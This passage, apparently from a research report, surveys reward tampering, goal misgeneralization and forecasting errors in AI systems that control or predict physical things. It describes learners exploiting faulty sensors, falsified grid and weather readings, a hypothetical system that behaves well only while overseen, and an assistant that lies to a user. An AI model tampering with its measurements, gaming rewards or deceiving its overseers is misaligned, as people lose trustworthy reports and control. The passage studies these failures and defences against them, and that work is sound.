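A standard learning algorithm exploited these bonuses. With the arm, it consistently found the button once the target appeared by chance inside the hidden region, because doing the intended task led it there. The four-legged robot ended up running worse than an identical learner that never received the bonus. The researchers suspect that seeking hard impacts made its gait unstable.

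The defence examines each new experience whose reward differs from what the system expected. It trains one copy of the system with that experience and one without, then uses the system's current estimate of what is valuable to compare how the two copies would behave. If the experience would lead to worse behaviour by that estimate, the system discards it. Over ten runs per task, robots with this defence did about as well as robots trained on the true reward, although training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

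A much simpler defence did nearly as well. The system learned to predict rewards while moving at random, before it had found any exploit, then trained on those predictions instead of the sensor readings. This worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the study's seven tasks, including all three robot tasks. It failed badly in one of the others, a small grid world where the early predictions were wrong. In one run with the four-legged robot, the controller learned to exploit errors in the predictions.

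Both defences rely on a period of accurate readings at the start. They were also tested on an easier problem than many real systems would face, because the robots' faults corrupted only the reward and left their other observations accurate. Opryshko and colleagues also tested an agent that had to water tomatoes on a grid and could step into a bucket that made every square look like a watered tomato. In that test, the more elaborate defence worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the tomatoes' true condition, and a robot whose camera gives false readings would not usually have such a model.

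The researchers wrote the faults into the reward by hand, so the experiment can't show how often real sensors have faults that a learner could exploit. But it shows that a learner with no model of people will exploit such a fault when there is one.

### Why tampering can pay

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) places these cases in a broader category called reward tampering, in which a system inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. The system might change the reward function itself, which is usually a program on a nearby computer, or falsify the information that reaches that function. In the paper's example of false information, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

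Everitt and colleagues count a change in a sensor's readings as tampering only if it takes the relationship between the readings and the relevant facts outside the range the designers intended. A robot can legitimately change its camera image by turning its head. But a robot that holds a photograph of a clean room in front of its camera is tampering, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

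AI models of physical systems have no special protection against false sensor readings. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks, describes sensor interference as especially relevant to AI systems that affect the physical world, and direct changes to the reward as especially relevant to software such as coding assistants.

Everitt and colleagues analyse the incentive with cause-and-effect diagrams. A system has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. In the water tank, the pump creates a jet, the jet raises the gauge reading, and the reading brings reward. If engineers move the gauge so that the pump can affect it only by changing the depth of the water, they break this chain, and the incentive disappears however capable the controller is. The diagrams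 are less useful for predicting trouble, because they can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one exists.

A system also gains less from falsifying a sensor that it needs for its own decisions. A car that blocks the camera it steers by will soon crash, but if a different camera measures its success, the car can interfere with that one without affecting its driving. The usual advice to measure performance with a separate instrument is therefore sound if the controller can't influence that instrument. If it can, an instrument that the controller also relies on may be better.

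One proposed solution is to base the reward on the controller's internal estimate of the world instead of on the sensor readings. If that estimate accounts for the controller's manipulation of the gauge, it would still put the tank level as low, so the manipulation would earn no reward. For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the estimate correctly, and inside a neural network such estimates are long lists of unlabeled numbers.

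Ramana Kumar co-wrote the paper and made the case against human models in the same year. Sensor tampering, as the paper describes it, does not require the system to have a human model.

### Asking the system what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the problem of interpreting a system's beliefs into a research programme. It describes a hypothetical AI system that operates the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. The system uses a predictor to forecast what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake.

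To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must contain, in some form, the information that something has happened to the diamond or the camera. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by adding a "reporter", which would use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer.

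Two very different reporters would give the same answers in all those training cases. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has inferred, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from watching the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage would mislead a person. Those are the cases where the answer matters, and the training data includes none of them. If people label even a few cases wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

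In this way, an AI can learn a model of people from a task that is only about a diamond and a camera. The same could happen with a water tank. If engineers train a reporter on labels taken from the gauge, it may learn to give the answers that an engineer reading the gauge would give.

But a tank is also much simpler than the situations that Christiano and colleagues have in mind. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. A very capable system might divide the world up in ways that no person would recognise. A pump controller deals with depths, flows and pressures, which engineers already know how to define. They can also measure the true depth with a dipstick, even when the gauge is wrong, and train the reporter on those measurements.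 This should favour the direct translator, as long as the engineers include the kind of tampering that later occurs.

### Detecting tampering without knowing the truth

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested ways to detect tampering with measurements when nobody can check the true outcome. They built four text datasets, so their results concern language models, not machinery. In one dataset, short computer programs describe a robber and a protector acting on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check whether the vault holds something as shiny as a diamond, whether it holds something as hard as one, and whether its list of contents includes the word "Diamond". In a typical fake success, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and altered code makes the other two checks pass.

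The detector is trained on simple programs, where the measurements are always right, and on complicated ones, where they may be wrong. The training data doesn't show which measurements of the complicated programs are right. The detector must score real successes higher than fake ones.

One of the more successful techniques relies on signs of failed tampering. If a system hacks only one of two cameras, their footage will disagree. A detector can learn the internal activity of a model when the model predicts that measurements will disagree, then check for the same activity when the model predicts that they will all agree. This did better than simple baselines on three of the four collections. On the fourth, where the measurements were tests of whether a piece of code worked, no technique clearly improved on the baselines. Disagreement is weaker evidence of tampering there, because faulty code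 often passes some tests and fails others. Real gauges also disagree without tampering, for reasons such as drift or delay.

Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, so no system was trying to evade their detectors. They still expect tampering detection to be enough for many practical tasks. One of their examples is a physical system, a power plant run by an AI that might hack the electricity meters, or buy power and resell it instead of generating any. Failures like these are concrete and show up within days, so people can measure them in several ways.

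More recent work looks for general signs of dishonesty inside the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, on a large and varied set of falsehoods. Each statement is false according to the text around it, whatever the model believes, so researchers can use the same set with many models. The paper reports that the probes detect sabotage effectively when they check each step an AI agent takes. This approach is promising for language models that operate machinery, but it is harder to apply to a pump controller, which makes no true or false statements.

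Looking for signs of tampering might also penalise an AI system for defending its sensors against outsiders. Roger and colleagues point out that the signs may look the same whether the system protected its sensors from an attack or someone successfully falsified their readings.

### False readings that agree with one another

Power grid operators dealt with false readings long before they used AI. Their software combines readings from many meters to estimate the state of the whole grid, and checks whether the readings are consistent with the laws that govern the flow of electricity. A faulty meter usually produces a physically impossible combination of readings, and the software can then find and discard the false reading.

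Suppose two power lines join into one. One meter reads the flow on each line, and a third reads the total:

| | Line A | Line B | Total | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 30 | 20 | 50 | Passes |
| One false reading | 40 | 20 | 50 | Fails, because 40 + 20 is not 50 |
| Two false readings that agree | 40 | 20 | 60 | Passes |

The readings 40, 20 and 60 describe a situation that could easily have occurred but did not, and no calculation that uses only these three numbers can reveal that it didn't. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved the general version for a standard simplified model of a grid in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, and confirmed it in simulations. The existing checks all relied on false readings being inconsistent with each other, but an attacker who coordinates the readings can make them consistent.

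Liu and colleagues stress that such an attack is difficult to carry out. The attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is generally hard to find out, and must alter meters or their readings before the software uses them.

Protecting some of the meters helps only if operators can work out the state of the whole grid from those meters alone. If only the meter for the total is secure and it still reads 50, an attacker could report 40 and 10 for the two lines and pass the check. If the meter on line A is also secure and reads 30, line B must be 20, and any other reading for it fails the check.

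### Falsified weather observations

An AI weather forecasting system takes no actions, so it cannot tamper with its measurements, but an outsider can alter them to produce false forecasts. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) showed this in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* with Google's GenCast, then the leading AI forecaster. They chose 100 cities at random from the world's thousand most populous and made tiny changes to the weather data from two days before a target date. The altered data produced false forecasts of extreme wind, heat and rain. With the largest changes they allowed, the forecast wind speed rose by an average of 111 kilometres per hour.

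False readings could also hide real disasters. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, but a rerun of the forecast with false readings no longer showed the storm reaching the city.

Imgrund and colleagues compare the changes to altering the data from a single satellite, or less than 0.1 per cent of all measurements. They are hard to notice because ordinary weather data contains larger errors. Even a statistical test based on perfect knowledge of those errors, which no forecaster has, would have detected the false data only about 3 per cent of the time.

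Such an attack would be considerably harder in the real world. The attacker would need a copy of the forecasting model and would have to keep up the deception as new forecasts replace old ones. The experiments altered the combined map of global weather that the model receives, but a real attacker would control only some of the raw observations used to make that map. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the model is fragile than that anyone could exploit it soon. Other work points to the same fragility. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) steered forecasts towards outcomes chosen in advance, and *FABLE* (2025) describes a method that changes the forecast in selected places while leaving it mostly unchanged elsewhere.

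Forecasters could compare the AI system's output with a traditional forecast, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. Imgrund and colleagues consider making this comparison whenever the AI system predicts an extreme event, but that would miss a hurricane hidden by false readings, because the AI system would predict nothing extreme. When the two forecasts disagree, the AI system may also be right, since it is often more accurate. Using only trusted sources of data would be safer but could make forecasts less accurate.

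AI may also give attackers more help. In *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Axios, 2026), Sam Sabin reports that the security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Three of the models produced a complete plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. The tests covered plans, not actual attacks, and did not focus on false readings, but they suggest that the expertise such attacks require is becoming less of a barrier.

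### When better sensors are enough

Installing more sensors can protect against accidental false readings. If each of three gauges gives a false reading 1 per cent of the time, and their faults are unrelated, all three will be wrong together only once in a million readings. This calculation does not apply to tampering or spoofing, because training selects for whatever fools all the gauges at once, and attackers look for it. For example, a single jet of water would affect all three pressure gauges if they were beside the same inlet.

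Sensors that rely on different physical principles are much harder to fool at the same time. Suppose the floor of a tank has an area of 100 square metres, and flow meters on the pipes show that 20 cubic metres more water left than entered in the past hour. The depth must have fallen by 20 centimetres. If the pressure gauge shows no change, something is wrong, and engineers can tell without knowing how the controller fooled the sensor. If a controller can take only a few simple actions, two or three such measurements may be enough to expose any false reading it could cause. Against an outside attacker, using different kinds of sensors helps only if some of them are out of the attacker's reach.

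Christiano and colleagues also recommend independent sensors but do not want to depend on them. They argue that a sufficiently capable system with complicated plans might still find a way around every sensor, and they consider it dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system. Both objections are much weaker for a controller that can only set a pump's speed and a valve's position than for a system that can redesign its surroundings.

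A later physical check can catch what the sensors miss, if it comes soon enough. A monthly electricity bill is a good test of whether a cooling system saved energy, because a month of false savings costs only money. But a weekly inspection is too infrequent to protect a tank that holds an eight-hour supply of water, and no later check can undo a single action that destroys the equipment.

Engineers can also use the results of these checks in training, so that the controller is no longer rewarded for causing false readings. But the controller then learns to satisfy the checks too. If someone measures the tank with a dipstick every Monday at nine, a controller that can tell the time may learn to keep the tank full only on Monday mornings. Measuring at random times prevents this, unless the controller can tell from its readings that the inspector has arrived.

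## Learning the wrong goal from physical training data

As long as a tank's gauge is accurate, "keep the gauge reading up" and "keep the tank full" earn a controller the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favor either goal, and nobody can tell which one the controller has learned until the gauge gives a wrong reading. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues say that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. The same problem can arise without a faulty sensor, because the training data usually fit more than one goal even when the reward and every reading are correct.

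### Pumping at six o'clock

Suppose the tank runs low at 6 p.m. on every day of training. A controller could learn either "pump when the water is low" or "pump at 6 p.m." Both rules start the pump at the same minute, so they earn the same reward. Then a factory opens and draws heavily on the tank at noon. A controller using the first rule starts pumping at noon, while one using the second leaves the town short of water until the evening. If the tank is still full at 6 p.m. on a wet day, the second rule makes it overflow.

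The evening peak in this example comes from people's habits, but an irrigation timer that opened a valve at six would have the same effect. The effect requires only that two things always happened together in training.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training may still produce the wrong goal even if it includes rare cases where the right and wrong goals call for different actions. Suppose a perfect controller earns 1 per day, and the two goals call for different actions on one training day in 1,000. A controller that always pumps at six, and earns nothing on that day, still averages 0.999. Real training stops short of perfection, and if it accepts any average above 0.99, it can accept this controller. Once the factory opens and the goals call for different actions nearly every day, the same controller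 may earn almost nothing. The theorem shows only that training can end this way. How often it does depends on which goals the learner picks up easily.

### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

A plug-in timer could also start the pump at six, but nobody would say that a timer has a goal. A pump failure would show whether the controller has one. If the controller switches to the spare pump, runs it for longer and still fills the tank by seven, it is pursuing a full tank at seven. If it keeps sending commands to the broken pump, it has memorised a routine.

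In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) turned this intuition into a calculation. It estimates whether a path through a grid came from an agent heading for some square or from a device that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is directly in front of it. They tested it on paths they had constructed. When a path led efficiently to the target's former location, the calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability that an agent had produced it. When a path wandered at random until it met a memorised route and then followed it, the probability was about 7 per cent, so the calculation treats following a memorised route as incompetence.

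Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unworkable outside small grids. In practice, researchers check whether the system still behaves skilfully in the new conditions. Shah and colleagues also require that the system could do the intended task in those conditions, at least after a little retuning.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 different levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the intended goal. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

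When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, so this is a clear case of a wrong goal. It picked up some coins, but mostly because they lay in its path. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5 per cent. That gap may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's score hardly changed.

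Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Shah and colleagues found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them everywhere.

In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the wrong goal was harder to train away. A simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and when the cheese was moved, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then placed the cheese in a gradually larger region around the corner during training. The mouse did better, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Engineers therefore can't use the 2 per cent figure, which comes from one game, as a general rule.

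They also found that two parts of one agent can learn different stand-ins for the intended goal. The CoinRun agent contained one network that chose actions and another that estimated how promising each situation was. The second network gave its highest estimates when the agent stood beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. An engineer who had inspected only the estimates would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

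### Which goal a learner settles on

If researchers could predict which stand-in goal a system will learn, they would know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to prefer goals that are simpler than the intended one or that bring more frequent feedback. In one of their games, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to collect every one. When keys were plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it had.

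Predictions about appearance are less reliable. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Whether that choice was wrong depends on which feature the designers meant, and the training never settled this. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. When the agents were tested on pairs of objects they had never had to choose between, shape usually mattered more than colour.

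Their agents had fairly consistent preferences in these tests, although nobody had trained those preferences into them. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess player's rating. In about 90 per cent of new pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

Most of the agents were trained twice, with different targets, and what they learned in the first round persisted after the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as their colour, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about whatever was new. A pump controller retrained for a different town may therefore keep its old goal. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It works well in their mazes, but nobody has shown that it works on machinery.

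### Clearing the forest

In the CoinRun and maze experiments, the researchers changed the conditions. A controller can also change them itself by getting better at its task. Shah and colleagues placed an agent on a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and gave it one point for each tree it cut down. New trees grew faster when more were standing. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 29 per cent with nine trees left, about 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none. The best strategy was to cut slowly when trees were scarce.

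The agent learned continuously, with no resets. At first it was so clumsy that the trees grew back faster than it could cut them, and any improvement in cutting earned more reward. Its experience therefore fitted "cut as fast as possible" and "cut sustainably" equally well. Once it became competent, it cut down every tree in most of its 256 copies of the grid. Its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave the last few trees standing. In a version where trees could not grow back from nothing, it never recovered.

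This case is harder to judge than the coin example. The agent had little experience of scarcity, so one could call the clearance a mistake caused by a lack of information. Shah and colleagues classify it as a wrong goal because the agent could already cut at different speeds and chose the fast one. Either way, engineers can't rely on early good behaviour. A controller drawing on a well that refills more slowly as it empties could look fine until it became capable of draining it.

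Short training runs can hide the same problem. In another of their grids, an agent earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields to protect itself. Agents trained in runs of 25 steps almost always had monsters around. In tests of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained in runs of 100 steps did not do this. Short training runs help limit the effect of errors in a world model, but they can also leave out the situations that would have corrected the goal.

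### Robots that pick up the usual object

Researchers built most of these examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. Robot policies provide less contrived evidence. Vision-language-action models learn mainly by copying demonstrations, so their training depends on correct demonstrations rather than a correct reward. In LIBERO, a standard test, a simulated arm does household tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The test scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes.

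In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested robot policies on changed scenes and instructions. Success rates that had been above 90 per cent fell to zero in some conditions. The robot arm still fetched the salad dressing when the researchers replaced the instruction with gibberish, and when they removed the dressing, it grasped at the air where the dressing usually stood. Grasping at nothing looks like a memorised motion, which is incompetence rather than a wrong goal.

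Later work suggests that memorised motions are only part of the explanation. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, first corrected how LIBERO-PRO's software delivers instructions, which is a reason not to rely on the exact 2025 scores. They then ran 381 trials of π0.5, a widely used policy, with altered scenes or instructions. It moved incoherently in only 4 per cent of trials and did what the new situation required, or nearly did, in 27 per cent. In the other 69 per cent, it carried out something familiar from its training, usually the original task.

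Nine of the trials separate a wrong goal from a memorised motion particularly well. The researchers swapped the positions of two objects and also shifted them, so a memorised motion would have missed. The robot used vision to adjust to the shift every time, but it went for the wrong object, whichever one stood roughly where its target used to be.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same preference in four policies, two of which they also ran on real robots. The researchers kept each scene the same but asked for a different object that was visible and within reach.

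| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object (%) | Went for the usual object (%) | Completed the task with the usual object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

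In the two policies whose internals were examined, the name of the requested object could be recovered almost perfectly from activity in the part of the network that processes the instruction. One would expect to find the name there, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, partly answer whether the robots could have done what they were told. They gave three policies new instructions in familiar scenes, and the policies succeeded 20 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers removed the object used in each scene's training task and kept the instructions the same, success doubled to 40 per cent. In those extra cases, the policies already had the skill, without any retuning, but the usual object had drawn them away. The policies still failed 60 per cent of the time with that object gone, so much of what looks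 like a wrong goal in these tests is probably a lack of skill.

The cause is the same as with the coin. Each training scene came with only one or a few tasks, so the model could infer the task from the scene alone. Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 completed 52 per cent of the standard LIBERO tasks with no instruction. *CAST* (2025) explains that a policy can ignore its instructions and still score well in training unless the same view sometimes requires different actions. Such a policy relies on an object's usual place on a table instead of a person's instruction.

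### What a controller has to know about its overseers

A controller that pumps at six needs only a clock. It behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, so a test on a day when the peak comes at noon will show that it learned the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system that such a test would miss. It pursues the wrong goal but predicts that its operators may shut it down if it behaves badly, so during training it does exactly what they want. Scoring its behaviour can't distinguish it from a system with the right goal. This variant requires much more than a clock, because the system has to represent that something will stop or change it depending on how it acts, and detect when that no longer applies. It may not need a model of human psychology, but it does need some model of its overseers or of the training process.

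A controller that fills its tank only for the Monday inspection falls in between. It may have learned only that the depth on Monday mornings affects its reward, even though its behavior looks evasive. One could find out by moving the inspection to Tuesday without retraining the controller. If it had learned only the pattern, it would keep filling the tank on Mondays and fail the inspection, whereas a controller that understood what an inspection was would look for signs of the new day.

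Similarly, a controller might behave differently on real equipment because real readings are noisier than simulated ones. If the controller had no model of its overseers, this change would be accidental, and as likely to make it too cautious as to make it harmful. A system with a hidden goal could use the same noise to tell that training was over.

A model of people can also make an ordinary stand-in goal more dangerous. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user, when it should have learned to arrange meetings where she prefers. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant talks her into a restaurant by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. The assistant's goal is as ordinary as a pump controller's goal of pumping at six, but the pump controller has no way to talk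 an operator out of switching it off.

The deceptive variant is easier to catch in one respect. Shah and colleagues point out that such a system must contain the information that its behaviour is not what people intended, which researchers could look for with tools that examine a network's internal activity. A controller that has simply learned the wrong goal contains no such information, so lie detectors won't help to catch it.

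### Varying the conditions

Physical conditions, however, are easy to vary. A simulator can move the evening peak to any hour, thousands of times, and it can calculate the correct reward each time because it contains the true depth of the water. To do the same for a chatbot, developers would need somebody to judge the answers in each new situation. The simulator's advantage is real, and the coin experiments suggest that even a little variation can help a lot.

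Varying the layouts in the training data also helps on real robots. Chen and colleagues trained one policy on 400 demonstrations with the objects in a single layout, and a second policy on 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts in which the same instruction required different movements. With objects in positions that neither policy had seen, the first succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30. Training on matching pairs of demonstrations together raised the number of successes to 35.

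But the training data has to vary in the right respects. In a simulated version, Chen and colleagues varied the destination but always had the robot move a bowl. When someone then named a new destination, the robot took the bowl to the old one in only 3 of 30 trials, down from 29 before. When someone named a different object, it still picked up the bowl. Langosco and colleagues' 100,000 CoinRun levels had the same weakness, because they differed in almost everything except the position of the coin.

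Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend using a second program to search for situations in which the controller does much worse than the best possible controller would, so engineers don't have to think of every combination themselves. Pumping at six works perfectly well on an ordinary day but badly on a day with a noon peak, so the program would keep presenting noon peaks until the controller stopped relying on the clock. They prove that if this training comes close enough to its ideal result, a wrong goal can reduce the reward only slightly, however rare the situations that expose it were at first. In tests on small grids, ordinary random variation produced wrong goals. The search methods produced fewer but did not eliminate them.

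The proof covers only situations that the simulator can produce, and it assumes that the reward is still correct in even the strangest of them. If the simulator can't vary the time of peak demand, no search will find the problem. Shah and colleagues note that many features of the world stay fixed throughout any training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. A lockdown that kept a whole town at home could move its peak demand by hours, and an engineer writing a simulator in 2019 might well have left lockdowns out.

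As a fallback for such cases, they suggest training several controllers and calling a person when the controllers disagree. One that pumps at six and one that pumps when the water is low would disagree at the first noon peak. But like world models trained on the same recordings, the controllers may all share one mistake, and requiring them all to agree may mean calling people out too often. Shah and colleagues would also like researchers to measure the risk by changing features that stayed fixed in training and counting how many changes reveal a wrong goal. In a simulated pumping station, researchers could do this quickly for every setting in the software.

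## Forecasting models that take no action

A weather model doesn't control anything, unlike a pump controller, which can cut off a town's water if it has the wrong goal. The model can't move a storm to make its forecast come true, and anyone can compare the forecast with the storm within days. This is the strongest argument that a predictor of a physical system is safe, and hurricane forecasting supports it. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares forecast storm tracks with the paths the storms took. By early September, Google DeepMind's model had been the most accurate of the year in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center. The data came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, rather than from Google.

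A model that only makes forecasts can still competently produce output its designers did not want, because it is trained to score well and the score is only a proxy for a useful forecast.

### A storm that cannot occur

Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second is equally likely to strike town A or town B, and the other town will be calm. Many AI weather models learned by minimising squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome at each place.

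| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Error if A is hit | Error if B is hit | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 20 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

Training therefore favours forecasting a moderate wind at both towns, which cannot happen. Naming one town scores no better than forecasting calm weather everywhere. With three equally likely towns, naming one scores worse, at about 2,133 against 1,600 for the calm forecast.

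Meteorologists call this the double penalty. As *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains, a forecast with a storm in the wrong place loses points once for missing the real storm and again for the one that never came. The paper also considers a general case. Let ρ be the correlation between forecast and reality, and σ the size of the forecast's swings compared with real ones. The average squared error is then:

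1 − 2ρσ + σ²

For a given correlation with real weather (ρ), a forecast's mean squared error is smallest when the size of its swings relative to real ones (σ) equals ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, the best-scoring forecast has swings half as large as those of real weather. Its error is 0.75 times the variance of real weather, while a forecast with realistic swings and the same correlation has an error equal to that variance.

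Small features are smoothed most because a small displacement can make the forecast miss them completely. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates that the penalty for placing a feature 50 kilometres off is 1,600 times as large for a compact storm system as for a planet-sized atmospheric wave. Training on squared error therefore keeps the waves and smooths away the storms. DeepMind's researchers knew about this early on. The supplement to *GraphCast* (2022), which introduced one of the first leading AI weather models, has a section on "optimal blurring" and how it affects comparisons with a physics-based model.

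GenCast, the later Google model that researchers fooled with falsified observations, avoids the problem by producing many separate forecasts. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes how the model turns random noise, step by step, into one possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, then uses that state as the input for the next 12 hours, and so on for 15 days. Different noise leads to a different forecast. In the example, about half of the forecasts should have a full-strength storm at A and the rest one at B. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reported that the model beat the best physics-based collection of forecasts on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 measures.

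Using squared error to score a probability, rather than a wind speed, does no harm. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a storm has a 50 per cent chance of hitting town A, a forecast of 50 per cent averages 0.25, and a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent averages 0.5. The true probability always has the lowest, and therefore best, expected score.

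### Record heat, cold and wind

Blurring should matter most for extremes, and a study from April 2026 seems to support this. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast and two other AI models that each give a single forecast. They tested the models on every case in 2018 and 2020 when the temperature or wind on land broke a local record for the month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each grid square and time separately.

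The AI models mostly beat the European weather centre's physics-based model on ordinary days but did worse on record-breaking ones. They forecast too few records, and their temperatures for the hottest moments were too low. This error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if something capped their forecasts near the highest value in the training data. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still outperform AI for extreme weather forecasts* quotes a member of the team calling the result a "warning shot" against replacing the older models too quickly.

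In October, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) replied that the comparison was unfair. An AI model trained on squared error estimates the average of the possible outcomes. The physics-based model calculates a single possible outcome, which may overshoot, so it has an advantage on days chosen because they were extreme.

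They instead compared whole collections of forecasts for 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than all 50 of the European centre's physics-based forecasts. The figure was 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast and 9 to 17 per cent for its successor, WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but the AI models still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports a similar advantage for AI even among models that give a single forecast. It estimates how accurate each model could be after the best statistical correction, and GraphCast beat the physics-based model for every kind of record tested.

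Wessel and colleagues studied one year and one variable, temperature, which varies smoothly. They also found that even physical events can be hard to verify. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, with only 317,268 in common. When they judged the forecasts against the other reconstruction, the AI models lost much of their advantage. When they used readings from 5,778 weather stations instead, the AI models regained the advantage, but by a smaller margin.

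Wind in tropical cyclones is a harder test. 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a University at Albany study of 385 cyclones. Google's cyclone model beat the official US models at every range from one to five days and gave fewer false alarms of sudden strengthening. But it tended to underestimate storms' peak strength, and its range of forecasts was too narrow, so producing many forecasts evidently doesn't fix every problem with predicting extremes.

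Some of that weakness probably comes from a lack of examples. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones*, Sun and colleagues removed all cyclones of Category 3 and above from a model's training data, and the model could then no longer forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

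The same mechanism may explain a forecast that surprised many people. In April 2024, Dubai had almost twice as much rain in 12 hours as the highest 12-hour total for that area in GraphCast's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025) that GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 millimetres five days ahead, and 60 fell. Similar storms with at least as much rain had occurred elsewhere in the northern hemisphere. GraphCast did much worse on rainfall that was extreme for the whole hemisphere, and the researchers found no sign that it had learned to extrapolate from weaker storms.

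### Which of these failures are misalignment

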